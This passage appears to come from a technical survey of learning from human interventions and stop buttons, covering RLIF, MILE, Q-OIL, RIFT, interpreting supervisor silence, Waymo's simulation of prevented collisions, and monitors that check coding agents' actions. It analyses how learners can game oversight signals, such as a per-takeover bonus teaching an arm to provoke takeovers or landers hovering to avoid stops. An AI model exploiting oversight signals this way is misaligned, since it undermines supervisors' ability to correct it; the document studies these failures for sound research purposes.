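A perfect action scores 1. Actions averaged 3.16 during takeovers and 1.91 in human demonstrations. If the best action left 20 steps to go, an action scoring 3.16 would leave about 63.

These are averages of ratios, so a few bad actions close to the goal can raise them considerably. An action that turns 2 remaining steps into 20 scores 10, although it adds only 18 steps. The estimates also depend on how accurate the learned reference policies are. Comparing takeovers with demonstrations is more informative than either number alone, but takeovers tend to begin when the robot is already in difficulty, which may explain part of the gap.

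The researchers also measured whether whole takeovers brought the robot closer to the goal. In 30.1% of them, the robot ended further from the goal than it started. In 83.0%, including those 30.1%, it made less progress than the reference policy would have made in the same time. The participants had to use a 3D mouse and two camera views, and someone who could push the arm by hand might have made better corrections.

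Even a good correction can be hard to imitate when the learner is developing a different strategy. For example, a supervisor may prefer that a robot grasp an object from the left while the robot is getting better at grasping it from the right. If the robot tries to follow both strategies, it may do neither well. In the study, the learner's final policy often chose different actions from the supervisor's in the same state, and those actions had estimated values at least as high.

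### Fitting the policy and the teacher model together

MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, also imitates corrections, but it learns from silences through their probit teacher model. It trains two neural networks at once. One is the robot's policy, and the other is a mental model, which predicts what the supervisor expects the robot to do. Training minimizes the sum

½ × error in predicting when the supervisor intervenes + ½ × error in predicting the human's actions

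The first term covers every row of the log, so steps where the supervisor did not intervene can also change the policy. The second term is the same as in HG-DAgger.

The teacher model compares the values of actions, but MILE has no reward from which to calculate them. It therefore assumes that the supervisor is more likely to choose better actions, following an exponential rule like the one Jeon and colleagues use for whole runs. The difference in value between two actions is then the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the policy gives a slow approach a probability of 0.6 and a fast one 0.1, the value of the slow approach is higher by log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.79.

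Suppose the supervisor would choose the slow approach and expects the robot to choose the fast one. If intervening takes an effort of 1, the model predicts an intervention with probability Φ(0.79), or about 79%. If the supervisor stays silent, the prediction was poor. Training can improve it by making the fast approach more probable in the policy, which narrows the gap in value. Training can also change the mental model so that it predicts the supervisor expected the slow approach. The silence alone isn't enough to tell which change is right. In the robot experiments, the researchers gave the mental model a sensible starting point by training it on three runs that they had also shown to the supervisor.

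In simulations of four tasks, MILE did as well as or better than RLIF, HG-DAgger and two other imitation methods after 15 episodes. RLIF did poorly on most tasks, possibly because it had too little data. When trained over many rounds on two tasks, MILE matched the supervisor's success rate within 10 episodes and then exceeded it. But this was the most favourable kind of test for MILE, because the simulated supervisor followed MILE's own model of the teacher.

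MILE requires more of the supervisor than the other methods do. The supervisor must decide when to intervene roughly as the teacher model predicts, and must also demonstrate good actions after taking over. The figures from *Q-OIL* cast doubt on the quality of those actions.

### A bonus for human corrections

The Q-OIL method treats corrections as suggestions about what to try. It needs a task reward, such as 1 for a successful run and 0 otherwise, as well as the record of interventions. Each action during a takeover earns a small bonus *b*, which encourages the robot to explore similar actions. If those actions don't lead to success, the robot should eventually learn from the task reward to do something else.

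Giving a bonus for each step of a takeover can teach a robot arm to cause takeovers, because reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier actions. Suppose the arm makes a mistake, the supervisor takes over for four steps, and each step earns a bonus of 0.1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bonuses are worth 0.34 at the start of the takeover. The mistake comes one step earlier, so it is credited with 0.9 × 0.34, or 0.31. An action that avoided the takeover would receive no bonus. If both actions lead to the same task reward, the arm will learn to make the mistake.

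To prevent this, *Q-OIL* keeps two separate estimates of value. *Q*_task leaves out the bonus, and *Q*_opt includes it for the current action only. The learner updates them towards these targets:

*Q*_task: task reward + γ × *Q*_task of the next action

*Q*_opt: task reward + bonus + γ × *Q*_task of the next action

Both targets use *Q*_task for the value of future steps. In the example, each human action still gets its own 0.1 bonus, but the mistake gets no credit for the bonuses that follow it. The robot's policy is trained to choose actions with a high *Q*_opt, with a weak added incentive to imitate the person's actions.

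When the researchers removed the separation on a 20 × 20 grid, the bonus spread to every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck. In the simulated arm tasks, performance with a single estimate fell as the bonus increased, while the version with two estimates worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

The bonus also has less influence as interventions become rarer, because the training data then contains fewer of them. This works only if the supervisor intervenes less as the robot improves. A supervisor who kept taking over out of habit would keep rewarding their own actions, although the task reward would still limit the damage.

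With simulated supervisors who reacted to stalled progress, Q-OIL learned three robot-arm tasks faster than the other methods and reached higher success rates. Its lead was largest when the corrections were poorest. Tests with real supervisors are more convincing, because the researchers based both Q-OIL and the simulated supervisors on the same observations of people.

### Results with real people

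The next table lists tests in which a person supervised the training of a physical robot arm. BC+RL, in the last two rows, combines imitation of the corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning. It is identical to Q-OIL with a bonus of 0.

| Method | Task | Starting point | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm | 5 imperfect demonstrations | 100% after 20 minutes |
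| RLIF | unfold a cloth | 5 imperfect demonstrations | 95% after seven rounds |
| MILE | fit a block through a matching hole | policy trained on 120 demonstrations | 80% after 12 supervised runs |
| Q-OIL | put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | large pretrained model and 25 demonstrations | 50%, compared with 0% for BC+RL |
| Q-OIL | pour coffee beans from a test tube | large pretrained model and 25 demonstrations | 70%, compared with 30% for BC+RL |

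The tasks and starting points differ too much to rank the methods. The results do show that a modest amount of supervision can be enough to train a working policy, at least when the robot starts with some demonstrations. MILE improved faster than the imitation methods on its task, but Korkmaz and Bıyık did not test RLIF on it.

The bottle task is a good test of the bonus because the bonus is the only difference between Q-OIL and BC+RL. Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts and BC+RL in none, and Q-OIL's training included 17 takeovers, compared with 36 for BC+RL. However, *Q-OIL* appears to have trained each method only once on this task, so some of the difference may be due to chance during training. The pouring task had only 10 attempts per method, and a difference between seven successes and three could easily be chance.

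On three further single-arm tasks, including unbuttoning a shirt, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than the other methods' and it required almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of this training, which kept the supervisor's skill roughly constant, but the results may reflect that person's habits.

In the broader comparison, four people supervised simulated arms, with one run for each person, method and task. Q-OIL outperformed HG-DAgger, which learned something but copied too many poor corrections. RLIF and HIL failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other, though HIL may need more time.

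RLIF's failure is harder to explain, given its perfect score on the peg. Luo and colleagues ran their robot at 10 steps per second, so 20 minutes of training was at most 12,000 steps, and fewer once resets are excluded. A shortage of steps therefore probably doesn't fully explain the failure. But longer runs make it much harder to trace a penalty back to its cause, and runs on one of the simulated tasks lasted about 400 steps, compared with at most 50 on the robot.

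The supervisors may also have intervened for different reasons. The operator in the peg task intervened when the robot seemed to be acting badly, which suits RLIF, whereas the four people may have waited for progress to stall. An engineer using RLIF could ask supervisors to step in as soon as they see a bad action, but none of these studies tested whether people can follow that instruction.

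## What the record omits: whether anyone was watching, and what would have happened

MILE and EIL learn from moments when the supervisor did nothing, and RLIF penalizes the step before every intervention. An engineer can't check what these methods learn against an ordinary log, because the log doesn't record whether the supervisor was watching or what the system would have done without the intervention. Collecting more entries doesn't help, because they omit the same facts.

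### What silence can mean

Suppose the mug arm rushes towards the shelf and nobody presses the button. The supervisor may have approved, or may have been reading a message. They may also have watched without noticing the speed, or noticed it and decided that a halt wasn't worth the trouble. The log shows no stop in all four cases, but only approval is good evidence that the fast approach was acceptable.

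Silence can even mean that the learner made a mistake. Many dog trainers, for example, give a treat for a correct response and nothing for a wrong one. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a learner that infers what each trainer's silence means.

Participants in their studies trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds, a rat approached from one of 12 points around the screen and the dog ran to one of the four edges. The participant could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In the first two studies, which recruited partly from dog-training groups, the researchers classified 227 training sessions. In 125, the participant rewarded most correct moves but did not respond to most wrong ones. In 93, the participant usually responded to both. In only six sessions did the participant mainly punish, and in three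 the participant rarely responded at all.

A stop button cannot signal praise, so every supervisor who uses one has to train in the style of those six sessions. They have to stay silent after a good action, even if they would have preferred to praise it.

### Inferring a trainer's habits

In the model of Loftin and colleagues, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. They stay silent with probability μ₊ if they think the action was correct and μ₋ if they think it was wrong. This gives:

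*P*(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

*P*(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

With ε = 0.05, a trainer who mostly rewards might have μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. Silence then follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so it is strong evidence of a mistake. A trainer who mostly punishes might have the opposite values, μ₊ = 0.9 and μ₋ = 0.1, which makes silence equally strong evidence that the action was right. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information about whether the action was right.

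The researchers' first algorithm, SABL, must be given μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. The second, I-SABL, infers them during training. Explicit rewards and punishments soon reveal the right move for some rats, so the algorithm can check whether silence more often follows right or wrong moves in those cases and use the result to interpret silence for the other rats. It considers every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ between 0 and 1, gives more weight to combinations that explain the history well, and looks for the policy that best fits the history under those weights.

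In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned the right move for all 12 starting points in 50% of sessions. SABL, which treated silence as uninformative, did so in 23%. Only 26 people completed any training, and most had experience with dogs and gave few punishments, which suits I-SABL. Most participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, responded to both correct and wrong moves, so there was less silence to interpret.

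Loftin and colleagues also measured how much misreading silence slows learning, using simulated trainers and a navigation task on a 15 × 15 grid. The table shows the average number of steps each learner took to identify the right policy.

| Learner's reading of silence | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| inferred during training (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
| no information | 153 | 191 |
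| the action was wrong | 65 | failed in most runs |
| the action was right | failed in most runs | 51 |

Learners that ignored the trainer's silence took more than twice as long to train as those that inferred its meaning, and those that misread it usually didn't learn at all. The trainer who mostly punishes is the most similar to a supervisor with a stop button. A learner that read this trainer's silence correctly needed only about 11 explicit signals, so it got most of its information from the steps without one.

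The inference is harder with a real stop button. Suppose a supervisor stops the same action in three of ten identical situations. The action may be wrong and the supervisor may miss most mistakes, or the action may be fine and the supervisor may be nervous. I-SABL could use rewards to help decide between these explanations, but a stop button provides none. Also, μ₋ covers every reason for letting a wrong action pass, so even a perfect estimate of it would not distinguish a distracted supervisor from one who didn't mind.

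The model also assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same. In the first volunteer study, participants changed strategy in about 15% of sessions, most often by starting to punish mistakes once the dog was usually right. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that whether people give positive or negative feedback on a decision depends on how the learner currently behaves, not just on the behaviour they want to teach.

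### When the supervisor looks away

The earlier signal detection example can show how much inattention matters. Faults occur in 1% of episodes, and while watching, the supervisor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Let π be the share of episodes with a fault, *H* the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *w* the share of episodes that the supervisor watches. If they look away at random and never stop an episode they aren't watching, then:

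*P*(fault | silence) = π(1 − *wH*) / [π(1 − *wH*) + (1 − π)(1 − *wF*)]

Out of every 10,000 episodes, a supervisor who always watches leaves 9,415 uninterrupted, and 10 of those contain a fault, or about 0.11%. A supervisor who watches 60% of the time misses 6 of the 60 faults that occur while they are watching and all 40 that occur while they aren't. As a result, 46 of the 9,649 uninterrupted episodes contain a fault, or about 0.48%. A learner that assumes this supervisor is always watching would underestimate the risk of an uninterrupted episode by a factor of about 4.5.

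An engineer can't determine the cause from the totals in the log, because a supervisor who watched everything, with a hit rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, would produce the same counts. If the engineer knew which episodes had faults, they would calculate a sensitivity *d*′ of about 1.98 and a criterion *c* of 0.89, instead of the 2.93 and 0.18 that apply while the supervisor is watching. They would conclude that the supervisor was bad at spotting faults and reluctant to stop the arm, and might offer training when the supervisor needed fewer distractions.

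The order of the episodes can help show whether a supervisor was away or overlooked a fault. A supervisor who leaves for ten minutes misses every fault in that time, while one who watches but overlooks things misses faults throughout the shift. Three broken mugs in a row without a stop therefore suggest an absence, but such a pattern appears only if faults are fairly common.

People also don't look away at random, since they may check their messages when the arm is doing something easy. Suppose the unwatched 40% of episodes contain only 10 of the 100 faults. The chance of a fault after silence is then about 0.20%, less than half the figure for random inattention. An engineer correcting for inattention therefore needs to know when the supervisor looked away as well as how often.

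### The outcome a stop prevents

If the supervisor stays silent and a robot arm breaks a mug, the fault is visible afterwards. But if the supervisor stops the arm, nobody learns whether it would have broken the mug, so an engineer can't calculate the false-alarm rate from the log.

In the example with full attention, the log shows 585 stops and 10 broken mugs. If every stop was needless, the false-alarm rate was 585/9,990, or 5.9%, and the hit rate was zero. If every stop prevented a fault, the false-alarm rate was zero and the hit rate was 585/595, or 98%. The log is compatible with both extremes and everything in between, so it doesn't show whether the supervisor prevented any faults.

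Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty the selective labels problem in 2017. In their main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial. Only released defendants can miss their court date, so the record doesn't show whether the detained ones would have. Because judges detain the people they consider risky, the released defendants aren't a fair sample. A judge may also have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the file, just as a supervisor may have seen a child reach for the shelf outside the robot's camera view.

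Their solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If courts assign cases at random, a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have detained, and those people's outcomes become visible. Engineers could compare supervisors in the same way. Suppose they randomly divide 20,000 episodes between the supervisor with a criterion of 0.18 and an equally observant one with a criterion of 1.

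| Supervisor | Stops in 10,000 episodes | Faults without a stop |
|---|---|---|
| strict (*c* = 0.18) | 585 | 10 |
| lenient (*c* = 1) | 136 | 32 |

The strict supervisor made 449 more stops and let through 22 fewer faults. About 5% of the additional stops therefore prevented a fault, and an engineer can calculate this without knowing the outcome of any single stop. However, this calculation doesn't show how many of the other 136 stops were needed. The comparison also results in 22 extra broken mugs, and nobody should run it where the fault could injure someone.

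### California's disengagement reports

For years, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). How far a company's cars drove between disengagements depended on the drivers as well as the cars, so ranking companies by that distance can mislead. If two companies had identical cars, but one hired drivers like the strict supervisor and the other hired drivers like the lenient one, the first would report over four times as many stops, even though its drivers let through fewer faults.

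Companies also drive on different roads, and the definition of a disengagement was open to interpretation. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new regulations, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. But Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the state's definition as limited to certain safety-relevant disengagements. The difference matters because, by their account, only a tiny fraction of all disengagements happened for safety reasons. In the 2014 and 2015 reports that Dixit and colleagues analysed, Google counted only the driver takeovers it considered necessary for safety. The public figures therefore depended on both drivers' decisions and the company's judgement about which ones to count.

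The California DMV has now abolished these reports. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), announced on 28 April, instead requires companies to report system failures, hard braking, immobilized vehicles, miles travelled and more information about collisions. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automated system from driving reliably. Some rules apply immediately and others later. According to Inside Global Tech, the duties also vary with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver.

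The California DMV says it made the change mainly because the old reports offered no meaningful insight into safety and because it wanted data on the system's performance without the effect of cautious driving practices. Companies had also argued that reporting routine deactivations was burdensome.

The new count should depend less on how nervous the drivers are. However, it may leave out takeovers in which nothing malfunctioned but the car was about to make a bad decision, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist. Someone also has to decide whether a system failure occurred. Collision reports don't supply the missing cases while a test driver is on board, because they omit the collisions that the driver prevented.

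### Simulating the next few seconds

Waymo, a self-driving car company, uses simulation to estimate what its human operators prevented. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo analysed 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven without one from January 2019 to September 2020.

After each disengagement, Waymo simulates the next few seconds as if the operator had done nothing. It gives its driving software the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover. For the results in the paper, Waymo used the software version that was running at the time. At first, every other road user in the simulation moves exactly as they did in reality. If the simulated car never overlaps with any of them, Waymo records no contact.

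If the simulated car overlaps with a recorded road user, that doesn't necessarily mean they would have collided, because the recorded road user was responding to what the operator did. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, and the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, so the recorded vehicle behind appears to drive into it. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and checks again for an overlap.

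The simulation predicted that without the takeover, more than 99.9% of disengagements would have involved no contact, but 27 would have. In two other cases, a real collision followed the takeover, and the simulation predicted a moderately worse one without it. Schwall and colleagues count these two as simulated, which gives 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones.

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
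|---|---|---|
| no injury | 14 | 16 |
| possible injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| possible injury, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |

A record of real collisions alone would have omitted five of the eight most severe events, because those five were simulated. In one of them, a driver was travelling the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped completely, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The most severe event in the dataset, a collision with a car that turned left across Waymo's path, was also simulated.

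The 99.9% figure counts every time the automated mode ended, for whatever reason, so it doesn't mean that almost all takeovers were false alarms. With 27 simulated contacts, it implies more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles or so. Google had selected 69 takeovers as necessary for safety, and 13 of those cases would have ended in a collision if the driver hadn't taken over. The share of takeovers that prevented a collision was therefore 19% among those Google selected and below 0.1% among all disengagements.

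Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that the simulation might have missed others. One reason is that Waymo's model of other road users always gives the same response to the same situation. If one in five drivers would brake too late, about 20 of 100 such takeovers would have ended in a collision, but a simulation that uses a typical reaction time would find none. Running many simulations with different reaction times would give a better estimate, and the researchers suggest that assigning probabilities to outcomes could improve the method.

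A simulation of the mug arm would need a model of the mug, the lamp and anyone nearby. It could probably predict half a second of motion well, but it would be much less reliable at predicting whether a person would pull their hand away.

### Running both choices

In software, researchers can sometimes copy the whole situation and try each choice. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a test environment in which language models use tools to complete tasks for a simulated user. They saved the state at 1,036 decision points and made a separate copy for each type of action the agent was allowed to take. There were up to four types: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. In each copy, the agent took one action of the assigned type, then continued on its own until the task ended.

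The researchers scored the 3,115 resulting outcomes by success, the cost of the interaction and whether the agent had made an irreversible change without permission. They then trained a controller called SURE-Act to choose between the types of action. It raised the agent's overall score in ToolSandbox by up to 0.0575.

The decision points came from an agent's own runs, with no human stops, but an engineer could apply the method to a supervisor's interruptions. When a user stops a coding agent, the agent could continue safely in a copy of the project and the conversation. If it corrects itself two steps later, the stop was probably unnecessary. But the copy needs its own version of everything the agent can affect, and some things can't be copied, such as a colleague who replies to the agent's email.

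A single replay may also be misleading. Suppose asking the user always leads to a score of 0.8, while acting immediately scores 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest. Asking is better on average (0.8 versus 0.7), but in a single comparison acting wins 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues ran each choice only once, and they show mathematically that labels from single runs can favour the worse action. Repeating the runs would reduce the problem but take more computing.

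### Judging with hindsight

When a replay isn't possible, someone who knows how a run ended can mark where an intervention would have helped. Zhao, Li and colleagues used this approach in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) to train HiSentinel, a small model that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. It allows the action, tells the agent to reconsider, or pauses to ask a person.

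A larger language model labelled moments in recorded sessions using what happened afterwards. People then reviewed the labels and rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions, so the judgement wasn't easy even with hindsight. HiSentinel learned partly from a teacher model that had access to the rest of the recording, but in use it receives only what has happened so far and the proposed action. It raised coding agents' task completion rate by up to 14% on one test and 10% on another.

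The labels are useful, but they are still opinions about what would have happened, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Each recording shows only one continuation, so if an agent deletes a file and the task later fails, the deletion may look like the cause even if the task would have failed anyway.

The method also works better for silences than for stops. After a silence, the recording shows what the agent did next, so a reviewer can look for the damage. After a stop, it shows only what happened once the person intervened, so the reviewer has to imagine what would have happened otherwise, as the supervisor did.

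A supervisor should not be expected to catch every fault that is clear in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by agents working in a command line. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. An engineer who treated every failure to interrupt these runs as a lapse of attention would blame supervisors for missing errors they had little chance of seeing.

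### Planting known faults

An engineer can measure the hit rate directly by planting harmless faults at random times and counting how many the supervisor stops. Suppose the supervisor who watches 60% of the time stops 54 of 100 planted faults. If they catch real faults equally often, the 46 real faults that got past them must be 46% of the total:

total faults = faults without a stop / (1 − measured hit rate) = 46 / 0.46 = 100

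The planted faults supply the number missing from the log, so we can calculate that the supervisor stopped 54 real faults. The other 297 of their 351 stops were false alarms, which gives a false-alarm rate of 297/9,900, or 3%.

The engineer could also separate attention from skill by planting events that anyone watching would notice, such as the arm waving at the ceiling. If the supervisor reacts to 60% of these, they were probably watching 60% of the time. Their hit rate while watching would then be 0.54/0.6, or 90%.

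The calculation is sensitive to errors in the hit rate. With only 100 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 44% to 64%, so the estimated share of stops that prevented a fault ranges from 10% to 23%, around a true value of 15%. Planted faults may also be easier to notice than real ones, which could cause a larger error. If the supervisor caught 80% of the planted faults, the engineer would estimate 230 real faults instead of 100 and conclude that more than half of the stops had been necessary.

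Planting faults also makes them more common, and people tend to miss a smaller share of signals when signals are more common. The test could therefore improve the attention it is supposed to measure. It also adds work for supervisors and may make them suspect that every fault is a test, which would be dangerous if they then hesitated over a real one.

### Recording gaze and reasons

A camera could show when the supervisor was looking at the robot arm. This would rule out some silences as evidence of approval, because a supervisor looking at a phone can't approve of an action they haven't seen. But looking at the arm doesn't prove that the supervisor noticed its speed.

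*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) infers rewards from people's facial reactions. Its observers kept their attention on the agent, but people outside a laboratory often have their own work to do. The paper names gaze and gestures as signals that future systems could add.

*Aligning Humans and Robots* uses brain activity instead of a button.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses a decoder to turn recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG) into feedback for a robot. For several participants, including some whose signals were harder to decode, learners trained on this feedback did about as well late in training as learners given a detailed reward function. Such a system doesn't have to wait for the person to press anything, but if the decoder detects no objection, the person may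 have had none or the decoder may have missed it.

Asking for a reason is simpler. After a stop, the arm's software could offer a few choices, such as "it was about to hit something", "I needed the shelf" and "I pressed by accident". The last two would keep the learner from penalizing an arm that had done nothing wrong. Accidents are common enough to matter, since Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of their volunteers' explicit feedback was mistaken, and one participant wrote that they kept mixing up the buttons.

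A supervisor's reason for stopping the arm can show what they expected it to do, but it can't establish what the arm would have done. If the reason is "I thought it would hit the lamp," the learner can check that specific prediction in a simulation.

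## What stops leave undetermined even with perfect records

Suppose the supervisor never looks away, reacts instantly and never presses the button by mistake, and the log covers as many runs as the engineer wants. The learner could then infer how likely a stop is in every situation the system gets into. Those probabilities might still not determine what the task is, or how much danger the supervisor would accept to get it done.

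### Many ways to avoid a stop

Pronovost and colleagues describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

*d*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × *P*(state *s* and action *a* at time *t*)

The factor 1 − γ makes these numbers add up to 1. The stop rate is then a weighted sum, where φ(*s*, *a*) is again the probability of a stop:

stop rate = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) × φ(*s*, *a*)

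If the system may also choose actions at random, the set of all possible behaviours is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Because the stop rate is a weighted sum, the behaviours with the lowest rate form a corner, an edge or a flat side of this shape. Mathematicians call each of these a face, so the researchers call the set of lowest-rate behaviours the minimal-intervention face.

Suppose the mug arm makes only one decision for each mug: approach the shelf slowly, approach it fast, or stay put. Its policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle. At each corner, the arm makes the same choice for every mug. If the supervisor stops every fast approach and nothing else, the stop rate is zero along the edge between "always slow" and "always stay put". Policies on that edge range from delivering every mug to delivering none. If the supervisor also presses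 the button whenever the arm stays put, only the "always slow" corner is free of stops.

More generally, the face is a single point if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, and it is large if they stop only one disaster. It tends to be large when supervisors want to prevent harm, because they have no reason to press the button when, for example, the arm is stationary and endangers nobody.

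A large face is a problem only if some of the policies on it are bad. Pronovost and colleagues therefore measure informativeness by the largest difference in true task reward between any two policies on the face. If a delivered mug is worth 1, this difference is 1 along the edge and 0 at the corner. It would also be 0 if the remaining policies differed only in which half of the shelf they used and the owner had no preference.

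The face also reflects later consequences. The supervisor may never stop the arm for speeding up 40 cm from the shelf. But if the arm then can't slow down in time, speeding up there always leads to a stop, so no stop-free policy speeds up there.

The researchers demonstrate this problem in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down in a landing area. Their simulated supervisor stopped the lander when it descended too fast close to the ground. RLIF, which trains a policy only to avoid interventions, produced landers that stayed away from the ground. Hovering never causes a stop, so it fully satisfies RLIF's objective, and more stops of the same kind wouldn't correct it. RLIF's policies also varied a lot between training runs, since nothing in the data favoured one way of staying up over another.

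### Choosing with a prior policy

Something other than the stops has to select a policy from the face. RIFT uses the prior policy π₀, which the system had before it began to learn from stops. It minimizes

stop rate + ω × average over visited states of Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) log[π(*a* | *s*) / π₀(*a* | *s*)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones. The weight ω is small (0.001 for the lander) and needs little tuning, since values within a factor of about 10 of the best one worked nearly as well.

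For a single decision, the solution has a simple form:

new probability of *a* ∝ π₀(*a*) × exp(−φ(*a*)/ω)

Suppose that under its prior policy, the arm approaches slowly with probability 0.5, approaches fast with probability 0.4 and stays put with probability 0.1. With a small ω, the probability of a fast approach falls almost to zero while the other two keep their ratio of 5 to 1, so the arm approaches slowly 83% of the time. RLIF's objective includes no prior policy and favors randomness among policies that cause no stops, so under RLIF the arm would approach slowly only half the time.

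Pronovost and colleagues prove a similar result for longer tasks if some policy avoids all stops. As ω approaches 0, RIFT acts as though every action that leads to a stop were forbidden and every other action earned a reward of log π₀(*a* | *s*). Under RLIF, the permitted actions earn no reward.

RIFT's exact solution is also guaranteed to have a lower stop rate than the prior policy, unless the prior policy already has the lowest possible rate. RLIF lacks this guarantee, and too strong a preference for randomness can raise its stop rate.

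However, the guarantee doesn't cover how well the arm does the task. Suppose another prior policy approaches slowly 5% of the time, approaches fast 60% of the time and stays put otherwise. A slow approach earns a reward of 1, a fast one earns 0.7 on average because it sometimes breaks the mug, and staying put earns 0. The prior policy's average reward is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.47. After RIFT removes the fast approach, the arm approaches slowly 12.5% of the time and stays put otherwise, so its average reward falls to 0.125. The supervisor was right to prefer the slow approach, and the stops have ended, but the arm is much less useful.

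No rule for selecting a policy can prevent such failures, because whenever the face contains more than one behaviour, the selected one is not the best under some reward function. RIFT therefore needs a prior policy that contains information about the task that the stops don't supply. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with a prior policy trained only to avoid stops. It succeeded at the task nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

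When the prior policy came from demonstrations, RIFT did better than RLIF on the lander and two simulated walking or running robots. Its advantage was largest when the prior policy was good and the stops were uninformative. RIFT worked even when the stops ruled out the simulated expert's descent speeds. The lander learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled for a second attempt. But when the stops concerned only the horizontal direction, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground, which the stops did not discourage.

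When the simulated supervisor missed 90% of the moments at which it should have stopped the lander, RIFT still succeeded in 99% of runs, compared with 45% for RLIF. False alarms reduced success more because each one cuts the run short and hides the states that would have followed. When they were frequent enough to interrupt 99% of successful runs, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, compared with 59% for RLIF. The researchers have not yet tested RIFT with human supervisors.

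RIFT also depends on how the software records the end of a run. If the software treats a stop as the end of the task, the learner loses all later reward, including the reward for staying close to the prior policy. In a test with the lander, this loss taught the system to avoid stops and ruined its landings, even with the penalty for a stop set to zero. RIFT therefore estimates the value of the next state as if the run had continued.

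### The scale of danger

Even a learner that knows the task may not know how much reward it should give up for safety. In the danger-forecast model of Poletti and colleagues, the probability of a stop depends on the supervisor's worriedness α multiplied by the expected danger ahead, *D*. Doubling the danger and halving α changes nothing in the log, but it changes what the learner tries to maximize:

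*P*(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × *D*) = 1 − exp(−(α/2) × 2*D*)

learner's objective: reward − *D* in one case, reward − 2*D* in the other

Suppose a shortcut past a lamp earns the arm a reward of 10, and a safe detour earns 7. If the shortcut has a danger of 2, it scores 8 and the arm should take it. If it has a danger of 4, it scores 6 and the arm should take the detour. A supervisor with α = 1 in the first case would stop the arm with the same probabilities as a supervisor with α = 0.5 in the second.

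Models that treat a stop as a choice between rewards have a similar ambiguity, because doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. The ambiguity is harmless in those models, since doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. In the danger model it can change the best policy, because the danger doubles while the task reward, which the learner sees directly, stays fixed.

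In the learning experiment by Poletti and colleagues, the simulated supervisor had an α of 1. A learner that assumed this value for a supervisor whose α was really 2 would infer twice the true danger and become too cautious. A learner could estimate α as well, but its behaviour would then depend on its prior, the beliefs about α and danger that it starts with. The researchers use an exponential prior for danger, which makes small values more likely than large ones. If a prior favours the wrong combination of α and danger, more stops can't correct it, because that combination fits every possible log as well as the right one does. An engineer would need another kind of evidence, such as how long a delay the supervisor would accept to avoid a broken lamp.

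### How much information a stop carries

An unlimited log is also a generous assumption, because stops supply information slowly. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. At a stop button, the answer is nearly always "no". If the probability of a stop is *p* per step, the average information per step is at most

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

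If the probability of a stop at each step is *p* = 0.01, the supervisor's signal conveys at most about 0.08 bits per step on average. A stop conveys up to 6.6 bits, and a step without one conveys at most about 0.014. An hour of supervision at ten steps per second yields at most about 2,900 bits. A person who instead showed the arm which of ten equally likely actions to take could convey 3.3 bits at every step, about 41 times the average for stop signals.

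The real figure will be lower, since most silences are easy to predict from the silence a tenth of a second earlier. The limit also falls as the system improves and stops become rarer, to 0.011 bits per step at one stop per thousand steps.

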